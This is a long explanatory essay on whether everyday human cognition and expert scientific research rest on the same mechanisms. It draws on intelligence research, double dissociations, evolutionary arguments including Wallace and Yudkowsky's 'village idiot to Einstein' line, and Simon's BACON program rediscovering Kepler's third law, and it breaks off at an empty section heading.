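# Whether ordinary human thinking and expert research ability rest on the same mechanisms

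## The question, the rival answers and what each predicts

Nearly every healthy adult can reason, learn, remember, use language and make sense of what they see across a wide range of everyday tasks. Together these abilities make up general cognition. Far fewer people can choose an open scientific or technical problem, pursue it and solve it, as working researchers do. Since at least the nineteenth century, philosophers and scientists have disagreed about whether this expert research ability rests on the same mechanisms as general cognition. A mechanism here is the process, in a brain or a machine, that produces a performance. The disagreement now matters in practice because it bears on whether an AI system that matches ordinary people is close to matching researchers.

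Someone at home whose loudspeaker hums might unplug the lamp beside it, then swap the cable, then move the phone off the shelf, listening after each change. When the hum stops, they conclude that the last thing they changed was causing it.

Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, two radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, had a similar problem in the 1960s with a large antenna that picked up a constant hiss. *Speed read*, a short history on the Nobel Prize website, describes how they spent a year ruling out causes, from radio signals in neighbouring cities to the pigeons nesting in the antenna. Removing the pigeons helped only modestly, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' research profile of Wilson, and the noise stayed an unexplained 3.5 kelvin above what they expected. Then, according to a Caltech account, Penzias learned in a casual conversation about an unpublished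 paper from Princeton. A group there had worked out that the Big Bang should have left faint microwave radiation all over the sky, at about that temperature.

Much of that year looks like household troubleshooting with better equipment. But the person at home has a short list of possible causes that includes the right one, while Penzias and Wilson ruled out every cause they could think of. They also had to trust their measurements enough to believe that a few leftover kelvin were real, and to judge that the leftover was worth a year of work. And somebody at Princeton had to think of looking for a remnant of the Big Bang. The dispute is over whether these differences are matters of degree, of training or of kind, and the story alone is consistent with all three.

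### Three answers

The continuity answer is that researchers use the same mechanisms as everyone else and differ only in degree, knowledge and practice. In *The Method of Scientific Investigation* (1863), the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley compared a scientist's thinking to a chemist's balance and an ordinary person's to a butcher's scales. Both weigh things, but the balance is far more precise. The philosopher Herbert Spencer held in *The Genesis of Science* that science and everyday knowledge use the same faculties in fundamentally the same way. Neither man had experimental evidence, and both reasoned from what scientific arguments look like once written down, which may be a poor guide to how people arrived at them.

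According to the added-skills answer, researchers share a common base with other people but have built skills on it that most people never learn. For example, someone who stops the loudspeaker's hum by unplugging the lamp and swapping the cable at the same time won't know which change worked. That is harmless at home, but it would ruin an experiment, so researchers learn to change one thing at a time. They also learn to calibrate instruments and tell small effects from noise.

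The separate-mechanism answer holds that research needs a process that ordinary thinking does not use. The philosopher of science William Whewell came near to this view in *Novum Organon Renovatum* (1858). He denied that an "Art of Discovery" could let everybody construct scientific truths the way a pair of compasses lets everybody draw exact circles, because each step needs "Invention, Sagacity, Genius". But his claim is about what can be taught, and a gift that no one can teach could still be an ordinary faculty that is unusually strong, so his position does not strictly require a separate mechanism.

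Continuity and added skills are not sharply distinct explanations, since both give practice a large role, but they differ in what practice does. If continuity is right, practice adds knowledge and makes existing processes faster and more reliable. If added skills are what matter, practice builds procedures that an intelligent adult would not discover just by trying harder.

The answers lead to different expectations about four kinds of evidence.

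| Evidence | Continuity | Added skills | Separate mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between everyday mental tests and research performance | Positive among people with equal knowledge and practice | Positive, but many high scorers cannot do research until they learn the skills | Near zero among people with equal knowledge and practice |
| Brain activity | The same areas work on both kinds of problem, in differing amounts | The same areas, with changes that follow the training | Some area or network works on research problems and stays idle in everyday ones |
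| Training | Gains build up with study and practice in a subject | Teaching a particular skill brings a gain that carries over to other problems needing it | Most people fall short however long they train |
| One ability without the other, in people or AI systems | Everyday ability without research ability, never the reverse | The same, and teaching the missing skills closes the gap | Both cases occur |

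Evidence from training is the best way to distinguish the continuity view from the added-skills view, because the two predict nearly the same results for most other evidence. It is a weaker test of whether research ability depends on a separate mechanism, since a failure to turn people into researchers might only mean that the teaching was bad. Brain activity is even harder to interpret. Two tasks can activate different brain areas because they place different demands on shared mechanisms, and the same area can take part in quite different processes.

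### What a correlation between tests can show

Intelligence tests set very different tasks, such as reasoning about abstract figures, memorising digits or finding synonyms. Yet people who do well on practically any of these tests tend to do well on the rest (Kovacs and Conway, 2019, *What Is IQ?*). This pattern of positive correlations among all the tests in a set is called the positive manifold. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, now called g, accounted for it.

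One common way to calculate g is to look for the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as any single number can. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, that number typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance. This sounds like a discovery about the mind, but very little is needed to produce it. Suppose there are $k$ tests and every pair correlates at $r$. The share of variance that the best single number captures is then

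$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

so ten tests that all correlate at 0.4 give 46%, whatever made them correlate. Kovacs and Conway make the general point: a general factor is a mathematical consequence of all-positive correlations, and g in this sense is a more sophisticated way of restating that the tests correlate.

Researchers disagree about whether g is also a cause of differences in performance. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares two cases. A factor analysis of readings from mediocre thermometers in many places yields temperature, which is real and causes the readings. An index that combines economic figures summarises the economy but causes nothing in it. The psychologist Arthur Jensen treated g as something like temperature, a source of differences in performance. Kovacs and Conway treat it as an index, like socioeconomic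 status. High socioeconomic status does not cause a person's high income, because income is part of what the status summarises.

Correlations alone will not settle this. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a model in which abilities help one another grow, with no common cause, can imply exactly the same correlations as a model with a single general factor. The index view is not a consensus either. *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, a reply to Kovacs and Conway's theory, suggests that the positive manifold probably reflects a real psychological trait, even if that trait is biologically a composite of many things.

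Explaining differences among people is also distinct from explaining a process inside one of them. In an example from van der Maas and colleagues, the amount of training may explain very well why some chess players beat others, but it explains almost nothing about how anyone plays. Similarly, if scores on everyday reasoning tests strongly predicted who made discoveries, that would fit continuity, but it would also fit two separate mechanisms if, say, poor schooling or childhood illness held both of them back.

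A weak correlation is also ambiguous. Among adults who all read fluently, reading speed may poorly predict who can write a good novel, although nobody can write one without being able to read. Research could depend on general cognition in the same way. Researchers also probably come mostly from the upper part of the range of test scores, where, Kovacs and Conway report, different tests correlate less strongly with one another than at lower scores. A correlation found in the general population may therefore not hold among scientists.

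### What a dissociation can show

A dissociation is a case in which one ability is present and another is absent. Dissociations in one direction are common, since most adults reason well about their homes and jobs but could not do publishable physics. This might seem to show that physics needs something extra that these people lack.

The case of the adult who cannot do physics is compatible with all three answers, because one ability can fail before another just by being harder, even if both use all the same mechanisms. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) gives the example of walking and running. Many people can walk but can hardly run, although running uses the same legs and lungs and only demands more of them. The psychologist Tim Shallice called this kind of misleading evidence a resource artefact.

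In a double dissociation, some people lose one ability but keep another, and other people show the reverse. For example, people with a broken leg can throw but not run, and people with a broken throwing arm can run but not throw. This is decent evidence that running and throwing depend on different parts. Presumably nobody can run but not walk, so running and walking would not show a double dissociation.

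The best-known examples come from patients with brain injuries, and *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two of them. In the 1960s, the dominant theory of memory was that new information passed through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory, so long-term memory needed everything short-term memory needed, and more. A patient known as HM fitted this theory well. After surgery on both sides of his brain, he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. But another patient, KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits and still learned new material for the long term normally. When Elizabeth Warrington first described the case to her colleague Shallice, he told her it was theoretically impossible. They later published on it together, and the theory lost ground to models with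 a second route into long-term memory.

Under both continuity and added skills, research needs everything ordinary thinking needs, and more. Someone who does original science while lacking general cognition, the research equivalent of KF, would therefore be evidence against both. The missing ability would have to be one that matters to the work. A mathematician who is very bad at recognising faces would prove little, because proofs don't draw on face recognition.

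Shallice also showed that each patient has to beat the other on one of the tasks to rule out the possibility that they differ only in how badly a single system is damaged. Suppose two tasks rely on one system and are scored out of 100. A mildly damaged patient gets 90 on task A and 70 on task B, while a badly damaged patient gets 10 on A and 30 on B. This looks like a double dissociation because each patient is better at a different task, but the second patient is worse than the first at both. A single system could produce these scores if performance on task A holds up under mild damage and collapses under severe damage. In the case of research, a scientist would therefore have to be worse at everyday reasoning than an ordinary adult, not just worse at it than at research.

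Even a proper double dissociation does not prove that two abilities rest on separate mechanisms. Chater and Ganis showed this with a small electronic circuit that can either repeat each letter it receives or hold on to one letter and ignore the rest. The circuit has no separate parts for repeating and holding, only a handful of logic gates that work together on both. Yet five kinds of damage stopped only the repeating, nine stopped only the holding, and sixteen stopped both. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2022, reprinted from a 1998 conference paper), Juola and Plunkett got apparent double dissociations from a neural network with a single mechanism, and attributed them to the extremes of the ordinary variation in the network's performance.

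Davies defends the method but accepts that a double dissociation does not strictly imply separate parts. He thinks such cases can support one theory over another, as other scientific evidence does, and KF's case is a good illustration. That seems the right weight to give them here. Finding a scientist without general cognition would be strong evidence against both the continuity and added-skills answers, but it would not settle what the separate mechanism was.

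### The human question and the machine question

Whether a machine must use one mechanism for both ordinary thinking and research is a separate question from whether humans do. Someone doing long division on paper keeps track of digits in memory and recalls multiplication tables, while a pocket calculator gets the same result by a very different process. Similarly, even if human researchers rely on general cognition at every step, a machine might reach research ability without it. And even if humans have a separate mechanism for discovery, one method of training might still give a machine both abilities.

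How far an answer about humans applies to machines depends on why it is true. If people need general cognition for research because research includes everyday tasks, such as reading what others have done, remembering what failed last week and noticing that a result makes no sense, then any system that does the whole job has to manage those tasks somehow. But if people use one mechanism for both everyday thinking and research because evolution gave them only one, that constraint doesn't apply to machines.

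Correlations are also harder to interpret for machines than for people. Krakauer notes that later AI models tend to beat earlier ones at everything, that developers train models on overlapping internet text, and that laboratories tune them to do well on known benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems). Any of these could make scores on different benchmarks rise together without a shared mechanism.

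Researchers also dispute whether to credit AI models with an underlying "intelligence" at all. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) distinguish "realism", on which a hidden property of the model explains its success across tasks, from "generality", which is just how broadly it performs. They argue that evaluators need only generality. In their main example, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo, and the one who looks for a common "athletic intelligence" fails. That engineer fails only because they stipulate that the sports make incompatible demands, so the example does not show that real tasks lack a common core. If a hidden property serves ordinary and research tasks alike, success at ordinary tasks is a reason to expect success at research, but a record of broad performance on ordinary tasks is not such a reason by itself.

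The three answers make predictions about AI only if we assume that AI builds up its abilities roughly as people do. If expert research uses the same mechanisms as ordinary thinking, the distance from ordinary to expert performance should be short, because much of the gap is knowledge and AI systems can absorb far more text than any person could read. If research also requires additional skills, the pace depends on whether training supplies them, and the published record may contain little about some of them, such as knowing when to abandon a project. If research relies on a separate mechanism, AI could stall at the ordinary level for a long time and then improve abruptly, or it could develop research ability before ordinary thinking.

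Without the assumption, an uneven AI system is much weaker evidence about people. A system that did better research than most adults but reasoned worse than they do about a humming loudspeaker would meet Shallice's standard for a double dissociation. It would show that the two abilities can be separated in a machine, but not whether they ever are in a human being.

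## Arguments from evolution and from the similarity of human brains

Natural selection is unlikely to have produced a separate mechanism for research. It can build complex organs such as eyes, but only slowly, and only if each improvement helps its owners survive or have children. Organised science is a few centuries old, and only a small minority of people have ever practised it. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, saw that abilities like these were a problem for the theory, though few scientists have accepted his solution.

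### Wallace's puzzle

Wallace raised the problem briefly in an 1869 article and expanded on it the next year in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*. He argued that selection cannot prepare a species for the future, because it only makes an animal good enough to compete with its neighbours. Yet the peoples whom Victorians called savages had brains nearly as large as those of Europeans, and prehistoric people seemed to as well. He put the average brain sizes of apes, "savages" and "civilised" people in the ratio 10 to 26 to 32. A hunter with no use for geometry therefore had a brain "very little inferior to that of a philosopher". Wallace concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution for a purpose.

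Much of his evidence was bad. He ranked races by intellect, relied on travellers' tales that some peoples could count only to three or five, and thought that hunting and gathering took little more forethought than a fox or a wolf shows. But the puzzle doesn't depend on any of this, because people all over the world can learn algebra, which nobody's distant ancestors needed.

In *Darwinism Applied to Man*, a chapter of his 1889 book, Wallace added an argument from variation. Selection removes individuals who fall short, so a trait it has shaped should be present in everyone and vary little. He reckoned that if the average is 100, most individuals should fall between about 80 and 120. He guessed that fewer than one person in a hundred had any real mathematical ability, and that a first-class mathematician had a hundred or even a thousand times as much as an ordinary person. He took this as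 independent proof that selection had not produced the ability.

But a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in results. Suppose a proof takes fifty steps and any mistake ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the proof about 61% of the time, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$, while someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will finish it about 0.5% of the time. The first person succeeds over a hundred times as often, although the two differ by only nine percentage points at each step. Real mathematicians check their work, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why Wallace's figures, even if they were right, would not imply a separate faculty.

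Wallace made a better argument in the same chapter, that a new cause can come into play without any visible break. Geologists once explained the shape of the land by uplift, erosion and volcanoes, then discovered that glaciers, which had come and gone gradually, had also carved a good deal of it. In the same way, an unbroken series of abilities from counting on fingers to calculus would not prove that one process underlies them all.

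### Old abilities with new uses

The usual modern reply to Wallace is that he was right that selection never favoured higher mathematics, but that the ability is a by-product of others that selection did favour. His puzzle then becomes an argument against a separate organ for research, because selection could not have produced one if discovery gave our ancestors no advantage.

Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), begins by arguing that foraging takes far more thought than Wallace believed. He cites the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how Yanomamö hunters catch armadillos. They identify an active burrow from the insects that gather at its entrance, smoke it with material from old termite nests, and seal the other exits when smoke comes out of them. Once, when digging had failed, a hunter pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it while others listened above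 ground for the knot. He then laid the vine along the surface to show them where to dig. The hunters were reasoning from indirect evidence, as scientists do in a laboratory.

Slow progress from beginner to expert is not unique to science, since foraging also takes years to learn. Pinker cites data showing that hunter-gatherer men produce fewer calories than they eat until age 18 and that their production peaks at 32.

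Pinker proposes that people apply concepts that evolved for objects, places, forces and social life to abstract subjects by metaphor, and then combine them. For example, we speak of prices rising, as if a number had a height, and a graph draws the price as a height. This could explain why a foraging species can do science. It is less useful for explaining why so few people make discoveries, since nearly everyone uses such metaphors.

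Writing is only about five thousand years old, so no brain area can have evolved for reading. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's theory of neuronal recycling proposes that learning to read retrains a patch of a child's visual cortex that evolved to recognise things like objects and faces, and that learning arithmetic similarly retrains areas that handle quantity and space. In his theory, an area can take on a new function only if it is close enough to the old one, so people who acquire the same skill should end up using roughly the same areas. Brain scans of mathematicians can test whether this holds for advanced mathematics.

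If research ability recycles brain areas that evolved for other tasks, that would rule out a part of the brain that evolved for research. It would not quite show that research and ordinary thinking use the same mechanisms, because an area that has spent years on a new task may run a process it did not run before. The mechanism in an adult researcher could then have the same origin as the mechanism for ordinary thinking but work differently.

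Another reply to Wallace is that much of the ability lies outside any single brain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to know-how that groups accumulate over generations. Wallace himself noted some evidence for this. He observed that the Romans would have written the year 1888 as MDCCCLXXXVIII, and that arithmetic hardly advanced until decimal notation arrived. Roman numerals are hard to multiply without converting them. But Wallace thought better notation let people use a faculty they already had, and he still asked where that faculty came from.

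*Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* argues that abilities such as reading and mathematics come largely from people's surroundings. People build stable environments full of organised information, which help later generations develop these abilities. On this account, small evolutionary changes to social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention were enough to start the process from a mind much like a chimpanzee's. *The origins of human cumulative culture* similarly notes that researchers have found most of the capacities for culture supposedly unique to humans in other species, with humans at the upper end of a continuum. It proposes that stronger selection for passing on culture moved humans to that end.

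These cultural accounts support the added-skills answer, because they explain expert ability by tools and procedures that a person has to be taught. They explain the difference between Isaac Newton and a prehistoric hunter better than the difference between Newton and his classmates, who had access to many of the same books.

### From the "village idiot" to Einstein

The similarity of human brains is also the basis of an argument about AI, which starts from *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. In everyday life, he observes, people picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He draws a longer line with a mouse at the left, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein almost touching, and a great deal of empty space to the right. The argument that grew out of this picture has four steps:

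1. Human brains all have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with only minor genetic differences between them.
2. As designs, the village idiot's brain and Einstein's are therefore far closer to each other than either is to a chimpanzee's.
3. If two designs are close together, getting from one to the other takes little engineering work.
4. An AI that reaches the village idiot's level should therefore reach Einstein's soon afterwards.

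The essay is mostly about how similar human brains are and how much more intelligent than Einstein a mind could be. The blogger Scott Alexander explained what this would mean for AI in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

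The whole argument depends on the assumption that if two designs are similar, getting from one to the other takes little engineering work, and there is not much to support this. Two copies of a program can differ by a single character, yet one runs and the other crashes, and a programmer may need a week to find the fault. AI developers are also not searching through human brain designs. Even if a small change would turn one human brain into a much better one, a machine with a different design might need a different change, and nobody knows how large it would be.

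It isn't obvious how to measure the distance between designs either. When the essay first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, a reader objected that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Judged by shared parts, the distance from a mouse to Einstein would therefore be tiny too. To put the chimpanzee far from the village idiot, Yudkowsky needs a finer measure of design, which the essay does not give.

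Experience with AI has so far counted against the argument. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reports that chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner level to surpassing the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the level of the village idiot to that of Einstein.

### Broken machines

AI Impacts, in *The range of human intelligence*, replies most directly to the argument that because human brains have similar designs, it should take little work to get from ordinary to expert ability. The research group points out that human bodies also share one design, yet the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. It argues that we should expect wide differences between people however hard or easy the brain is to improve.

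The reason is harmful mutation. Every generation brings new mutations, and selection removes the harmful ones only gradually. In the simplest textbook model, a harmful mutation arises at a rate $\mu$ per generation and costs each carrier a fraction $s$ of their expected surviving children. Its frequency then settles at about

$$\frac{\mu}{s}$$

If $\mu$ is 1 in 100,000 and $s$ is 1%, one in a thousand copies of the gene will have the mutation. If 10,000 places in the genome behave like this and all affect the brain, the average person, with two copies of each, carries 20 harmful mutations, and by luck alone some people carry 12 and others 28. The numbers are invented, but the calculation doesn't depend on how hard it is to find a mutation that would improve the brain, so people would differ from one another whether such mutations were common or almost impossible to find.

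AI Impacts compares this to breaking a random piece of a machine, which usually makes the machine worse but doesn't mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person has nearly the same brain design as a living one, but nobody would conclude that an AI at the level of a dead human is almost at the level of a living one.

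Alexander thinks the mutation argument leaves too much unexplained. He accepts that mutations may account for why people differ, but the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems to him immeasurably greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein. His objection is fair if the argument is meant to explain how wide the human range is. To answer Yudkowsky, though, the argument only has to show that we can infer little about engineering effort from the similarity of brains and the variation among people, and it does.

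How much harmful mutations affect intellect is a separate, unsettled question. The answer depends partly on how mutations interact, as Kalinka (2013) explains. If two harmful mutations do much more damage together than their separate effects would suggest, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction removes them efficiently, but if they do less damage than expected, they should be harder to remove.

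Genetic studies have also traced part of the inherited variation in intelligence test scores to common gene variants with tiny effects, which are hardly defects. If the effects add up, a person with every favourable variant would outdo anyone who has ever lived, and the brain's existing design would have plenty of room for easy improvement. Alexander mentions the physicist Stephen Hsu's calculation that genetically engineering people to have all the favourable variants could put them a hundred standard deviations above average, and compares it to a growth supplement that makes you five light years tall. Effects that add up within the normal range need not go on adding up far outside it. Still, AI Impacts accepts that knowing where the variation comes from could support stronger conclusions about how hard the brain is to improve.

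Uneven talents are also hard to explain by broken parts. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) points out that a general fault, such as poor connections or inefficient neurons, should make a person worse at nearly everything, yet some people are brilliant in many fields and bad at mathematics. Faults in particular parts would explain such people better, but only if mathematics relies more heavily on those parts than other subjects do. That would be a modest departure from the simplest version of continuity.

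### How wide the human range is

The disagreement over Yudkowsky's line is partly about how to measure differences in intelligence. Alexander tries the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times, against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger by subtraction (five points, against two). There is no biological basis for choosing one calculation over the other as the measure of intelligence.

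Alexander also compares brain volumes, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 European-American men and range from 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. He calls the gap between the largest and smallest human brains about the same as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's, but by his figures the second gap is larger, at 550 to 775 cubic centimetres compared with 450. He also acknowledges that brain size is only a rough guide to how well people think.

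Alexander's preferred explanation is that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are large. He illustrates this with a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If an AI project took five years to get from nothing to the chimpanzee's level, it would need another 45 years at the same rate to reach Einstein's, and would spend more than 37 of them between the village idiot and Einstein. Alexander made up the scores to show that such a world is possible, and he finds the idea hard to believe. On this scale Einstein has more of what everyone has, so Yudkowsky's picture could be wrong even if genius has no separate mechanism.

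### Counting neurons

Neuron counts offer a more precise comparison than brain volumes. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a method of dissolving brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. Her group estimates that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, including about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer on which much of perception, language and planning depends. In most mammals, larger brains have their neurons more thinly spread, but in primates the number of neurons grows roughly in proportion to brain size. The human count is about what would be expected for a primate with a brain as large as ours, so Herculano-Houzel describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain.

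If she is right, the evolution of human intelligence did not require a new kind of brain or a new organ for research. But the result also weakens the argument that similar designs must have similar abilities. Humans do physics and chimpanzees do not, even though the human brain is in many respects a larger version of the chimpanzee brain. The same idea leads Alexander to worry that intelligence might be like the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but could then be made much bigger by adding more hydrogen.

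Neuron counts don't consistently match intelligence, however. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but most are in the cerebellum. Only about 5.6 billion are in the cortex, fewer than in a human's. But Alexander's *Neurons And Intelligence* notes that pilot whales have an estimated 37 billion cortical neurons, about twice the human number. He wonders whether whale neurons conduct signals more slowly, whether the count is wrong, or whether whales are more intelligent than we think. Until this is resolved, the cortical count is hard to rely on as a measure of intelligence.

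Neuron counts also leave out how the neurons connect. Humans have grammatical language and chimpanzees do not, and the total number of neurons does not explain why. If a research mechanism consisted of unusual wiring among ordinary cells, these counts would not reveal it.

### Differences that people acquire

Matthew Barnett argues in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019) that participants in the debate confuse how quickly people learn with how well they perform what they have learned. Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, would beat Barnett easily, but Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five. It would be fairer to compare him with people who have practised as much. In Barnett's view, people with equal background knowledge and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates, and a good part of the variation in human ability comes from differences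 in what people have already learned.

Barnett's view is close to the continuity answer, but his support for it is thin. He observes that people follow lectures and read at similar speeds, but this may be poor evidence of how quickly they come to understand group theory. He accepts that some people seem unable to learn calculus however hard they try, and compares them to broken machines. If someone breaks a different part in each of a hundred identical machines, some will stop, some will slow down and some will carry on as before. But Barnett also counts procrastination and a wandering mind as broken parts. With a definition that loose, almost any failure to learn could be blamed on a broken part, which makes the claim that undamaged people learn alike very hard to test.

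In *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky denies that great scientists are a separate kind of being. He suspects that Einstein differed from many other brilliant people mainly in that he picked an important problem, found a good angle on it and kept at it for years. But choosing a problem well is part of expert research ability, so this explanation leaves part of that ability unexplained. Einstein may have chosen well because he was lucky, because he had learned how to choose, or because he could see something that his equally clever colleagues could not.

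Barnett quotes the educator Sal Khan, who thinks people underestimate how many could learn calculus or do cancer research, as they once did with reading. Khan suggests that four hundred years ago, when perhaps 15% of western Europeans could read, a literate clergyman might have guessed that 20 or 30% were capable of it, which would have been far too low. Khan's view about cancer research is an untested hope, since schools have never tried to train everyone to do it.

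The evolutionary arguments make it unlikely that evolution built an organ for research, for the same reasons that it is unlikely to have built one for reading. But they cannot show that the differences people acquire are small. Although a fluent reader and an adult who never learned to read inherited the same kind of brain, years of practice have given the reader a process for turning marks on paper into words that the other adult lacks.

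## Experiments and computer models of scientific discovery

The evolutionary arguments don't establish what researchers do when they make a discovery, or whether most other adults could do it too. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied these questions more directly by giving people small discoveries to make in the laboratory and by writing computer programs to reproduce famous ones. Much of this work came from Carnegie Mellon University, where Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, defended an unusually strong version of the continuity answer.

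### Discovery as ordinary problem solving

In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) argues that we don't need a separate theory of scientific discovery. In his view, scientists use the same general processes as chess players choosing a move, doctors making a diagnosis or volunteers solving puzzles in a laboratory.

The main process is heuristic search. Someone who has forgotten the six-digit code to a family safe could try all million possibilities, but will probably start with birthdays. Starting with birthdays is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that picks out promising possibilities without guaranteeing that the answer is among them. Simon thinks scientists search in the same way, although they have far more possibilities to search through, which may be formulas, experiments or instruments.

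Simon explains insight as recognition. When an answer seems to come from nowhere, the person has recognised something familiar, much as we recognise a friend's face without working through its features. He gives an example from his own research on how often words occur in a book. About half of the different words in a book occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth occur three times. Simon saw that these fractions fit the formula

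$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)}$$

where $i$ is the number of times a word occurs. To explain the formula, he rewrote the fractions in terms of factorials (products such as 3 × 2 × 1). He vaguely remembered seeing similar expressions in a book of integrals, looked through it and found the function he needed.

At some point, Simon began to picture the words as water flowing down through a series of pools, each kept at a constant level by the one above. This image helped him find the mechanism behind the formula, but he admits that his theory does not account for where the image came from. He was also reconstructing his thoughts more than thirty years later, without notes, so the story is more useful as an illustration of his theory than as a test of it.

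Simon's stronger evidence comes from computer programs. If a program with only ordinary problem-solving rules makes a historical discovery from roughly the information the scientist had, then those rules are sufficient for the discovery. This doesn't show that the scientist used the same rules.

### BACON and the planets

The best-known of these programs is BACON, which Simon wrote with Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow. One of the laws it rediscovered is Johannes Kepler's third law of planetary motion, published in 1619, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun to the time it takes to go round. BACON looks for laws like this with three rules:

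1. If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
2. If one quantity rises while another falls, multiply them.
3. If a quantity stays constant, or nearly so, propose that as a law.

Let $D$ be a planet's distance from the Sun, measured so that the Earth's distance is 1, and let $P$ be its period in years. Applying the rules to three planets gives these numbers:

| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
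|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

Distance and period rise together, so rule 1 prompts the program to calculate $D/P$. This ratio falls as $D$ rises, so rule 2 prompts it to multiply the two, which gives $D^2/P$. That quantity rises while $D/P$ falls, so rule 2 applies again:

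$$\frac{D}{P}\times\frac{D^2}{P}=\frac{D^3}{P^2}$$

The result is very close to 1 for every planet, and rule 3 turns it into the law that the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period. A patient teenager with a calculator could carry out these steps without knowing any astronomy.

In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, the historian and philosopher of science Albrecht Heeffer doubts that BACON explains much about Kepler. He points out that the program's first version did not use real measurements. Its three planets had distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, and BACON's creators acknowledged contriving these numbers to fit Kepler's third law exactly. A later version used realistic distances and allowed for some error, but it received angles describing each planet's motion instead of periods, and Heeffer could not find angles in that form in Kepler's book.

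Heeffer also notes that many other formulas fit the three invented planets. One of them is

$$P=\frac{11}{60}D^2+\frac{17}{12}D-\frac{3}{5}$$

and he suspects that BACON missed it only because its rules were set up to find Kepler's law. He is right that a program that only multiplies and divides will favour laws of Kepler's type. But his formula fails as soon as we add Mercury, whose distance is 0.387, because it gives Mercury a year of about minus nine days. The objection is therefore much stronger against the demonstration with three planets than against a search that uses all six planets Kepler knew.

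Kepler's own route to the law was less direct. He had been working on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations for seventeen years when the idea came to him on 8 March 1618. He tested it, got the calculation wrong and rejected it, then returned to it on 15 May and found that it fitted. Kepler believed that God had designed the universe using geometry and musical harmony, and Heeffer argues that he would therefore think of a proportion first and then check it against the observations, rather than extract the law from the data. This account fits the rest of Kepler's work well, although Heeffer accepts that nobody knows exactly how Kepler came to this idea.

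Even if Heeffer is right about Kepler, Simon's broader thesis could still be true. Thinking of possible proportions and testing them is also a kind of search. Heeffer agrees that we should explain discovery as problem solving, but he objects to the claim that the search starts from the data.

### Students with Kepler's numbers

If BACON's method is ordinary problem solving, ordinary people should be able to use it. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 people the distances and periods of the planets and asked them to find a law that summarised the numbers. The columns had no meaningful labels, and nobody told the participants that the numbers described planets. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close.

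Qin and Simon recorded the participants as they worked, and attribute each person's success or failure to how they searched. The participants mostly searched among possible formulas, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. Someone who only tried multiplying the distance by one number and adding another, for example, would never reach the law. In the recordings of the successful participants, Qin and Simon found no creative process that people don't also use on other kinds of problem.

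Four of the 14 participants succeeded, which is good evidence that a person does not need a rare gift to get Kepler's law from Kepler's numbers. It is weaker evidence about the general population. Qin and Simon describe the participants as having ordinary intelligence, but they mean enough to do well at a good university. The participants had also presumably learned about squares and cubes at school, and they knew that there was a law to find.

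I also expect recordings to miss some of what matters. People can report the formulas they try, but they may not be able to say why a new formula occurred to them, just as Simon could not say where his pools of water came from.

### Choosing the problem and the data

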